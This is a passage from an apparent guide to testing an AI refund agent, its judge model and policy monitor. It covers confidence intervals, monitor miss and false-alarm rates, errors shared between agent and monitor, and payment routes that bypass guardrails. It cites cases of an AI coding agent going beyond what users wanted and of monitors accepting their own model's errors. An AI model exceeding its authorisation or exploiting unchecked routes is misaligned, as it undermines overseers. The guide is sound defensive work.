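The agent's behavior varies randomly between runs, so the tester has to make these comparisons using rates over many runs. Suppose the agent refunds the toaster 90% of the time under either name. One run under each name will then give different outcomes 18% of the time, even though the agent treats the two customers identically. *AgentAssay* proposes measuring how often the current version breaks a relation and treating a clear rise in the next version as a regression.

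A judge is the most flexible oracle but the hardest to trust, so the shop should use one only for what code can't check, such as whether the agent described the refund accurately to the customer.

Each of these oracles gives a verdict on one run or one pair of runs, so the shop also needs a rule for combining verdicts. Dobslaw and colleagues call such a rule an aggregated oracle. They suggest that a strict requirement, such as a data format, should hold in every run, while a softer one, such as politeness, might need to hold in only a majority of runs. In 2025 they found that three popular testing tools, Promptfoo, DeepEval and Giskard, had no way to combine the results of repeated runs of the same input.

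### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts 465 of 500 conversations, or 93%. To measure the judge's accuracy, people grade a separate set of conversations. The judge accepts 196 of the 200 they grade as good (98%) and 20 of the 50 they grade as bad (40%).

Let p be the agent's true success rate, a the share of good conversations that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad ones that it accepts. The share that the judge accepts overall is

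q = p × a + (1 − p) × b

and solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (a − b).

Here p is (0.93 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40), or about 91.4%, so the agent fails in about 8.6% of conversations, not 7%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *AgentAssay* describes the problem less accurately because it multiplies the probability that the agent is correct by the probability that the judge is correct, which leaves out the bad conversations that the judge accepts.

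The correction also widens the 95% interval, which for 465 acceptances in 500 goes from about 90% to 95% without the correction to about 86% to 97% with it. Nearly half of the variance in the corrected result comes from the small number of conversations that people graded. The formula would divide by zero if a judge accepted good and bad conversations equally often, because such a judge provides no information about the agent.

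The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new conversations as on the ones that people graded. This can easily fail if, for example, a new main model explains its wrong refunds more persuasively and the judge accepts more of them. Like a monitor, a judge that runs on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's mistakes.

The shop can avoid this assumption by having people grade some of the same 500 conversations, such as all 35 that the judge rejected and a random 100 of those it accepted. If 9 of the 35 and 96 of the 100 are good, the estimated share of good conversations is 0.07 × 9/35 + 0.93 × 0.96, or about 91%. People have to grade conversations again for every test, but this method is safer when the agent has changed a lot.

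*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the automated grader for bias. Government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote the report. People also disagree with one another, so it would be sensible to have two people grade each conversation independently.

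### What a given number of trials can show

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method works badly when the rate is close to 100%. If all 100 trials succeed, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval is much better in such cases. For an observed rate r in n independent trials, its two ends are

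(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If all 100 trials succeed, the interval is about 96% to 100%. If 95 succeed, it is about 89% to 98%.

The main model's contract requires a permitted outcome at least 97 times in 100. If a test gives 95 successes in 100, the interval for the true rate is 89% to 98%. That range includes 97%, so the test doesn't settle whether the requirement is met. With 500 tasks, the lower end of the interval reaches 97% only if the agent fails on seven or fewer. An agent whose true rate is exactly 97% would fail on about 15, so an agent needs a true rate clearly above 97% to have a good chance of passing.

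Trials without any failure also leave some doubt. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 independent trials would all succeed with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below a smaller bound takes proportionally more trials. This also applies to requirements that should hold in every run, because 300 trials without a violation are compatible with a violation in about one conversation in 100.

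Detecting a small decline takes even more trials. Suppose the current version succeeds 95% of the time and a new one only 90%. The shop needs about 435 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one where none exists. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number. A team that compares two prompts on 20 conversations each usually can't tell a decline of this size from luck.

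### Repeated runs are not new tasks

All these calculations assume independent trials, and it is easy to run many trials that aren't. Suppose the shop runs 20 tasks 50 times each, and the agent succeeds every time on 18 of them and fails every time on the other two. If the shop treats this as 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval is 88% to 92%. But the other 49 runs of each task only repeated the first result, so the shop effectively has 18 successes in 20 trials, with an interval of about 70% to 97%.

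Most agents are between these extremes, with some tasks much easier than others. For N tasks with k runs each, the variance of the estimated success rate is roughly

B/N + W/(N × k)

where B is the variance of the success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. More tasks reduce both.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the February 2026 report AI 800-3, distinguishes two rates that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. The 1,000 runs measure benchmark accuracy on the 20 tasks almost exactly. The shop needs to know generalized accuracy, because next month's customers will send different messages. NIST notes that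 two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Indeed's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends running each input several times, then bootstrapping by resampling the inputs to get a confidence interval. For the refund agent, a program would draw 500 tasks at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, keep all the runs of each task together, and calculate the success rate. It would do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of these rates as the interval. The method fails if every run succeeds, because every resample then gives 100%. In that case, the shop should use a Wilson interval with one result per task.

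NIST's report also uses a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty along with each language model's ability. This method often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

Repeated trials also show whether failures are predictable. For example, two agents might both succeed 90% of the time overall. The first succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a given task is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its chance of eight successes on a randomly chosen task is 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the shop can find out which complaints it mishandles and send those to a person.

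Researchers at Princeton University measured this kind of consistency by running each task five times. They tested 14 leading models released between early 2024 and late 2025, and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, and newer models may be more consistent. For the refund agent, a reasonable plan would be to run all 500 tasks once to estimate the overall rate, then rerun a random 50 several times to measure the agent's consistency.

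### What NIST's guidance asks for

NIST released a draft of broader guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results when evaluating language models and agents. According to the Princeton comment, the draft names two sources of variation that add together, the random sampling of outputs and the choice of test items. These correspond to the two kinds of variance above.

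The draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to warn that a single run can't establish that a system does something reliably. They are right about agents like this one, where an occasional wrong refund costs money. The draft already recommends that evaluators quantify their uncertainty and qualify their claims, so a shop that followed it would at least report its 95% with an uncertainty interval.

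Under the guidance on benchmarks, too, the shop has to write most of its own test, because no public benchmark contains its refund policy. A later NIST draft addresses this problem more directly. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft offers a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments, including assessments of agentic systems.

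### AgentAssay and sequential testing

*AgentAssay*, which Bhardwaj published in March 2026, combines many of these statistical methods in one tool. A developer describes a scenario with one input, the properties expected of the output and an evaluator that marks each run as acceptable or not. The developer also sets a threshold, acceptable error rates and a maximum number of trials. The tool then runs the agent repeatedly, records a trace of each run and calculates a Wilson interval.

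The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, 45 successes in 50 trials and 90 in 100 are both inconclusive, but 180 in 200 is just enough to pass. An agent may go live automatically only if every scenario passes and the tests have covered enough of its tools, paths and states. A failure blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. The inconclusive verdict is the most useful part of the design because it stops a team from treating a lack of evidence as a pass.

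To save money, the tool can also test sequentially, using a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each trial it updates a score that compares two hypotheses about the agent's success rate, and stops as soon as the score reaches either of two limits. Suppose the hypotheses are 90% and 80%, with a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. Each success lowers the score by ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12, and each failure raises it by ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. It therefore passes if its first 20 trials all succeed, and fails if its first five all fail.

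AgentAssay's formulas imply that this test needs about 54 trials on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (Its worked example gives 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't match the formula.) A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100, so sequential testing roughly halves the number of trials.

Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction in trials, 78%, from experiments with four models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. Sequential tests stopped after 22 trials, compared with 100 for the fixed test. But every trial passed, so 78% is the reduction for an agent that never fails. The reported variation in the number of trials is zero because an unbroken run of successes always reaches the limit at the same point. The success rate also never dropped, so the results don't show whether the shorter test would have detected a drop.

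The claims about "behavioural fingerprints" have the same weakness. A fingerprint is a list of numbers that summarises a run, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its output was. The tool compares the fingerprints of two versions with a statistical test on all the numbers at once. This could be valuable because an agent may start taking twice as many steps before its success rate falls. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, when pass rates detected none. However, the experiments that deliberately introduce regressions were still in preparation. Without a known change to detect, it is impossible to tell how many of these detections were false alarms. The paper's text also gives different figures, 79% and 80%, for the same tests.

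The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. This can reveal broken rules, but the paper acknowledges that it can't show whether a new version has got worse, because the new version has not yet produced any traces.

AgentAssay's rule for reporting regressions makes it miss some drops in performance that it is meant to detect. It reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least δ, the smallest drop that the developer cares about. Suppose δ and the true drop are both five points. The observed drop will by chance be smaller than five points about half the time, however many trials the developer runs, so the probability of detection stays near 50% rather than the 90% given by the paper's theorem at the usual settings. To catch a five-point drop reliably, the developer would need to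 set δ well below five points.

The tool's recommended limit of 30 trials for routine checks is also low. With 30 trials of each version, a simple comparison would detect a fall from 95% to 80% only about 55% of the time. According to the paper, 30 trials are adequate for detecting drops of 15 points or more.

All the guarantees assume that trials are independent and that the success rate stays constant during the test. Bhardwaj lists several ways these assumptions can fail. For example, the provider might reuse earlier replies to identical requests, or update the model halfway through. He suggests varying the temperature between trials to avoid reused replies, but the test would then measure the success rate over a mixture of temperatures that no customer encounters.

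A more basic limitation is that each scenario contains only one input. A hundred trials of the kettle complaint estimate how often the agent handles that complaint properly, but provide little evidence about how it handles the complaint about the dropped blender. The experimental tasks were also small. They produced average outputs of 106 to 561 tokens per trial, far less than a long conversation with several tool calls would.

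The shop can still use the sequential test for its overall success rate if each trial is a new task drawn at random from the usage profile. It should then report the verdict and the error rates it chose in advance. An ordinary Wilson interval calculated when the test stops would be misleading, because the results determined when to stop.

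## Testing monitors and other safeguards

The shop can use repeated trials to estimate how often its agent makes mistakes, but the cost of those mistakes also depends on its safeguards, which can fail in three ways. The monitor can misjudge a refund. A refund can be paid through a route that never calls the monitor. Or the monitor can correctly reject a refund, but the harness pays it anyway. Measuring the monitor's accuracy tests only for the first of these failures.

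| Question | Test of the 200-dollar cap | Test of the policy monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Does it judge correctly? | Submit 200.00 and 200.01 dollars | Run it on labelled refunds and count misses and false alarms |
| Does every route to a payment call it? | Script a 250-dollar refund on each route and check that no money moves | Replace it with a mock that rejects everything, script a refund on each route and check that no money moves |
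| Does its verdict take effect? | Let the harness retry a refused refund, then check the ledger | Make the mock reject slowly, crash or return nonsense, and check the ledger each time |

The tests in the last two rows check ordinary code, so a mock monitor and one run of each script are usually enough.

### Detection, false alarms and thresholds

The policy monitor gives each proposed refund a score, and the harness holds the refund for human review if the score is above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of policy violations that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of permitted refunds that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

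When violations are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false even if it has a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate. Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 refunds and 100 of them break the policy. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 90 of the violations, but also 999 of the 99,900 permitted refunds. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts, about 8%, would be correct.

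A higher threshold might catch only 70 of the violations but cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%. The shop would get about 170 alerts, 41% of them correct. The better threshold depends on the costs of reviews and missed violations. If a review costs 3 dollars and a missed violation costs 80, the lower threshold costs about 4,070 dollars (1,089 reviews and 10 misses) and the higher one about 2,910 (170 reviews and 30 misses). If a missed violation costs 200 dollars instead, the lower threshold is cheaper.

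This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, which is optimistic when most alerts are false. Some evidence comes from auto mode, a learned monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that checks each tool call instead of asking the user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that several plans would use it by default. According to the website Hyrax, which reported Anthropic's figures, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the monitor blocked 937. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the decline within a session suggests that an employee who has to review a thousand mostly false alerts may miss more of the real ones as the review goes on.

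Auto mode also illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that the monitor's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of actions from a set of 52 in which Claude had really gone beyond what the user wanted. The full pipeline wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%. That may be reasonable for programmers who hate interruptions. With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

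A detection rate depends on which violations are in the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. This doesn't contradict the 17%, because the testers deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. In the same test, 27 of the 49 alerts were right, or 55%. This looks much better than the 8% in the shop's example because more than half of the actions in the stress test were violations. The share of correct alerts is therefore a poor way to compare monitors tested on different cases. The shop should report detection separately for each kind of violation, such as late claims, damage caused by the customer and refunds for someone else's order.

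### Calibration and misses in live use

A monitor's scores are calibrated if they match how often refunds with those scores break the policy. For example, about 30% of the refunds that score 0.3 should be violations. A monitor can rank refunds well without being calibrated, and a good ranking is enough if the shop chooses its threshold by trying several on labelled cases. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability.

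Calibration also depends on how common violations are. Suppose the shop calibrates its monitor on a test set in which half of the refunds are violations. In that set, a score of 0.9 means that the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. In live use, the odds before anyone looks at the score are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score therefore means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1%. (This assumes that violations in live use get the same range of scores as those in the test, and likewise for permitted refunds.)

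One way to get a score is to ask a language model how confident it is, but the shop should check such a score on labelled cases before it sets a threshold. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested stated confidence in four fairly small open models solving mathematics problems. It stayed between 95.1% and 99.9% even when the models made their first mistake. On a measure of how well confidence separated mistakes from sound steps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.500 and 0.561. These results may not carry over to the shop, because larger models may do better and judging another model's refund is a different task.

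Once the monitor is live, a person reviews every alert, so the shop learns about false alarms but very little about misses. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) point out in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* that early monitoring methods often worked on prepared test sets but failed in operation, where inputs are less orderly and no labels give the right answer. They propose adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but acknowledge that it can raise many false alarms by flagging inputs that a robust system should handle.

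Checking random refunds is a slow way to find missed violations. In the first example, there are 10 among the 98,911 refunds that the monitor did not flag, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any. It would be more productive to read refunds that scored just below the threshold and to follow up any that the accounts department later questions. The shop can also check whether the live monitor's detection rate has changed by sending labelled violations through it every week, with the payment tool disconnected.

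### When the monitor makes the agent's mistakes

Testing a monitor on labelled violations can overstate how much it helps, because those violations may differ from the mistakes the agent makes. Suppose a weaker version of the agent gets 5% of its refunds wrong, and the monitor misses 10% of the violations in a prepared test. If the monitor also misses 10% of the agent's errors, 0.5% of all refunds are wrong and get through. If it misses 40% of the agent's errors, 2% of all refunds are wrong and get through.

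There are several reasons to expect the agent and the monitor to fail on the same cases. They may share weaknesses, as the two agents in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment did. They may also receive the same bad information. If the retriever returns last year's policy, with a 60-day limit, the agent will propose a refund for a 45-day-old order and the monitor will approve it, even if the two models have nothing in common. Some cases are also hard, so if the agent gets one wrong, the monitor is more likely to get it wrong too.

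Engineers studied the same problem in ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 versions of a small missile-defence program, written by students at two universities. The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If failures had been independent, about 126 such cases would have been expected (calculated from the paper's test statistic).

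Some of these mistakes were common misunderstandings. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it is useless. They limited this conclusion to the one problem they had studied. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

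*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, and this error appeared across different agents and programming languages.

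Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, so voting did little about the shared mistake. A second opinion seems most useful against unusual errors.

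In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by 12 models failed independently on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43 to 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where an independent check would be most useful.

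These studies are about programs, whereas a monitor judges answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

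When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. This failure should worry the shop most. However, the figures of 60% and 42% exclude all questions on which one model was right, so they are not miss rates for a monitor. The grader would have caught the error on those questions.

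*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides evidence closer to what the shop needs. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced each answer. Each model's odds of accepting its own errors were 2.32 to 8.53 times its odds of accepting other models' errors. If those ratios applied to the shop, a monitor that missed 10% of other models' errors would miss between about 20% and 49% of its own. Questions about medical images are very different from the shop's work, but the 40% in the example is plausible for an agent and monitor that share a model.

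Using a different model should help, and some evidence from agentic tasks is encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This doesn't prove that the errors are independent, since independent errors would overlap by only about 5% if two judges were each wrong on 10% of cases. The paper also compares judges with each other, while the shop needs to compare its monitor with its agent.

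Adding more monitors and taking a vote does not reliably correct their errors. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer.

The shop can measure the overlap by having people identify the agent's real errors without seeing the monitor's verdicts, then counting how many the monitor flags. A test of 500 conversations with a 5% error rate gives only 25 errors. If the monitor misses 10 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 23% to 59%, so the shop will have to keep adding errors from later tests. Giving the monitor the complete current policy, instead of the retriever's selection, would remove one cause of shared errors.

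### Finding every route to a payment

The shop can make payments by more routes than the one its programmers had in mind. The agent might call the payment tool directly, the harness might retry a failed payment, or a nightly job might process refunds that were waiting for a manager. A second agent for business customers might use the same payment service. Xiong and colleagues found that tests fully covered half of the policy checks they sampled, but even fully testing a check provides no evidence about routes that bypass it.

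Frameworks can create such gaps without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of its documentation for building agents, warns that guardrails (checks that can stop a run) "don't run everywhere" when they are attached to an agent. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. Suppose the shop adds an agent that sorts messages and passes refund requests to the refund agent. An input guardrail attached to the refund agent, which used to check every request, would no longer run.

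Guardrails on tools also have gaps. OpenAI lists several routes they do not cover, including handing a task to another agent and the built-in tools for operating a computer or running shell commands. If the refund agent could run shell commands on a machine that held the payment key, it could reach the payment provider without going through the check on the payment tool.

Dai and colleagues examined 157 open-source projects and found more than one route to the same kind of action in 152 of them (96.8%). Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a shell, file tools, a browser and outside extensions. In 123 projects, an action that one mode checks might be reachable through another, such as an automatic mode that doesn't ask for approval.

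The researchers also counted tests:

| Kind of test | Projects with at least one |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or exercises resembling an attack | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's message. Dai and colleagues conclude that tests rarely target boundary, adversarial or multi-step failures. The figure of 8 projects strongly supports this for adversarial tests, but the evidence is weaker for boundary tests, because 95 projects had security or safety tests and some were good. For instance, Browser Use checks that its agent can't get around a list of permitted websites by putting login text in the address.

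These figures show whether a project's files contain a safeguard or test, not whether it works. Of the 152 projects with overlapping routes, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, but not necessarily on every route. Overlapping routes are not a confirmed weakness either, since a project may protect all of them properly. The researchers could also have missed protections that exist only in a hosted service. The study is good evidence that developers need to check for gaps, but it doesn't show how often a dangerous action would get through.

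The shop can find its own routes by searching its code and configuration for everything that holds the payment key or calls the payment provider. It should then run the scripts from the table on each one. Giving the key only to one small service that checks the cap and requires the monitor's approval before every payment would be safer still. New routes would then have to go through the same checks. As a backstop, the shop can compare the provider's payment record with the monitor's log every day. A payment without a matching verdict means there is a route nobody listed.

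### Making sure the verdict takes effect

A monitor can correctly reject an action but do so too late to stop it. Arcjet, which sells competing security software, points out that input guardrails in OpenAI's toolkit run at the same time as the agent by default. It quotes OpenAI's warning that the model may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers. Running both at once saves time when the agent only looks up orders, but a refund should not go out until the check has finished. The toolkit has a setting that makes the agent wait. To test it, the shop can use a mock monitor that takes ten seconds to reject a refund, and check that the payment tool received no call in the meantime.

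The monitor can also crash, and the shop has to decide whether refunds then go ahead or wait for a person. Waiting is safer for payments, although an outage will annoy a lot of customers. One line of configuration may control this behavior. For example, OpenAI's guardrails library has an option to raise an exception when a guardrail fails to run properly, which is separate from how it handles violations. The shop should test a timeout, a crash and an unreadable reply, because different code may handle each one.

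Human approval adds a delay between the verdict and the action. In OpenAI's toolkit, a tool call that needs approval pauses the run, and the application can save the state and resume later. A test should check that no money moves during the pause, that a rejected refund stays rejected after the run resumes, and that approving the same request twice pays only once. It should also change the amount from $64 to $640 after the approval and before the payment. The test fails if the harness pays $640, because the person approved only $64.

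Some systems send the verdict back to the agent and rely on the agent to fix the problem. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work in the command line and check their own results. About 93% of the errors the checks reported were real, but the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Such feedback can improve the agent's work, but the harness should still block the refund until a new proposal passes the check.

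Dai and colleagues recommend that each high-risk route have a test that fails when someone removes the required safeguard. The shop can check this the way it measures a mutation score, by deleting the call to the monitor from a copy of the harness and running the tests, at least one of which should fail.

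## Testing the assembled system and locating faults

The shop has now tested its harness, main model and monitor, mostly with mocks in place of the other parts. It still has to test them together, because some failures appear only when the real parts interact. When such a test fails, the shop has to work out which part to change.

### Why tested parts do not make a tested whole

*Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) lists conditions that any rule for deciding when a program has been tested enough should satisfy. One is that adding tests to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Two others, antidecomposition and anticomposition, concern programs made of parts.

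Antidecomposition means that tests sufficient for a whole program may be insufficient for one of its parts, because the program may use only some of what the part can do. The refund cap blocks everything above 200 dollars, so end-to-end tests of the refund agent never send the payment tool a larger amount. If the tool mishandles amounts above 1,000 dollars, the fault won't affect the refund agent, but it will affect a second agent for business customers that uses the same tool with a cap high enough to allow such amounts.

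Anticomposition is the reverse. Tests may be sufficient for one part, and their outputs may be sufficient to test the next part, but the same tests can be insufficient for the two parts in sequence. Suppose the harness summarises long conversations, and the payment tool handles both first refunds and second partial refunds. One test has a short conversation with a second refund, and another has a long conversation with a first refund. Together they exercise everything each part does. But neither test has a long conversation with a second refund, where the summary might leave out the first refund and the agent might pay again. The Codex summary that omitted finished edits was a real bug of this kind. With ten parts that each behave in two ways, two tests can exercise every behaviour, but there are 1,024 combinations.

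*INFUSE Test Management* (Kaiser and Perry, 1988) applied the axioms to object-oriented programs, which are built from reusable units called classes. Kaiser and Perry found that a class generally needs retesting in every context where it is reused, though they had expected that programmers could test it once and then reuse it freely. A 1990 article made their argument better known. The lecture notes *Testing Object-Oriented Software* give an example in which a function m calls another function n. A new class inherits m unchanged but has its own version of n, so m now calls code that its old tests never ran.

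The shop's main model also needs retesting when a new retriever gives it different paragraphs. Accidents can happen even when every part works as designed (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026), so checking each part cannot replace checking the system.

### Multiplying reliabilities

A builder can estimate a system's reliability from that of its components. In Cheung's 1980 model, each component has a probability of working correctly when called, and each pair of components has a probability that one hands over to the other. The model assumes that components fail independently, that which component runs next depends only on the current one, and that a single error makes the whole run fail. For a fixed sequence of steps, the probability of success is the product of the steps' reliabilities. If each of twenty steps works 99% of the time, the run succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

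An agent's loop has no fixed length. Suppose each turn is correct with probability R and another turn follows with probability c. The probability s that the whole run is correct is then

s = R × ((1 − c) + c × s)

because a correct turn either ends the run or leads to another turn with the same prospects. Solving for s gives R(1 − c)/(1 − Rc). If R is 0.99 and c is 0.95, a run without errors lasts 20 turns on average, and s is about 83%.

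These results assume that errors at different steps are independent, which was not true of the chains of agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. If each of 20 steps is correct in 99% of real runs, between 80% and 99% of runs are free of errors, depending on how often errors at different steps occur in the same run.

An agent can do better still, because it may notice an error and recover. If it misreads order 5512 as 5521, it may see the wrong customer's name in the record and look up the right order. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs half of its errors in time, its effective success rate is 99.5% per step, and it completes 20 steps about 90% of the time.

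A 20-step system can succeed much less than 80% of the time if each step's 99% success rate comes from tests in which all the earlier steps went well. In the assembled system, a step may receive a vague summary or a half-relevant policy paragraph from earlier steps. If the first ten steps still work 99% of the time but the last ten only 97%, the whole run succeeds about 67% of the time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that gave a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

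The 99% is therefore only useful for this calculation if it comes from inputs like those the step will receive in the assembled system.

### The same component with different inputs

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 99% of easy complaints and 80% of hard ones (all figures in this example are illustrative). If 90% of complaints are easy, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80%, or 97.1%. This narrowly meets the 97% required by the main model's contract.

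The shop then adds a router that sends most easy complaints to a simple web form. Of every 1,000 complaints, 800 easy ones go to the form, and the agent gets the other 200, half of them easy and half hard. Its success rate falls to 89.5%, although nobody has changed the agent.

Customers aren't necessarily worse off. Before the change, the agent got 29 of the 1,000 complaints wrong. Now it gets 21 wrong, so the new arrangement is better if the form makes fewer than eight mistakes on its 800 complaints. The shop can find out only by measuring the whole system as well as the agent.

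In 2001, Hamlet, Mason and Woit proposed a way to handle such changes. The developer of a component publishes a separate reliability for each class of input, and whoever assembles the system weights these figures by the share of inputs the component will receive from each class. The shop should likewise record the 99% and the 80% separately, which would have let it predict the 89.5% before installing the router. The prediction assumes that the easy complaints still reaching the agent are as easy as before, which is doubtful, since the router probably removes the easiest ones.

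Weyuker illustrated the same problem with a text formatter that a company tests for secretaries and later gives to programmers. She argued that testing should cover the whole specification, whoever the expected users are, because features that nobody plans to use "have a way of becoming used". She suggested adding limits to the specification where testers have covered only certain uses. A main model has no complete specification, so testers should report these limits alongside its success rate.

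### Adding real parts one at a time

If the shop replaces all its mocks at once and the agent fails, any part could be responsible. The fault is easier to locate if the shop adds one real part at a time and reruns the same tasks after each addition. The success rates below are illustrative and come from 500 tasks per stage.

| Stage | Newly real | Still mocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness, with look-up and payment tools on test accounts | Main model, retriever, monitor | Every scripted test passes |
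| 2 | Main model | Retriever returns paragraphs chosen by hand; monitor approves everything | 96% |
| 3 | Retriever | Monitor | 91% |
| 4 | Monitor | Only the customer | 92% |

The success rate drops at stage 3, but the retriever may still pass its own test. If that test checks only that the right paragraph is among those returned, the retriever could pass while also returning an outdated paragraph that contradicts the right one. The model never received such contradictions when a person chose the paragraphs. The shop could fix the problem by changing the retriever, deleting old policies or telling the model to prefer the latest date.

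Kaiser and Perry built a tool, INFUSE, to organise this kind of work for ordinary software. It combines the most closely connected modules first and replaces stubs with real modules as they become available. It also skips old tests whose results cannot have changed because the module still uses the same stubs. They warn that this shortcut fails if the modules or stubs behave unpredictably, so the shop can use it for the payment tool but should rerun tests that involve the real main model.

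At each stage, the shop should also inject faults by passing something wrong to the next part to see how it responds. Useful faults look valid, because the harness should already reject malformed messages.

| Boundary | Injected fault | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
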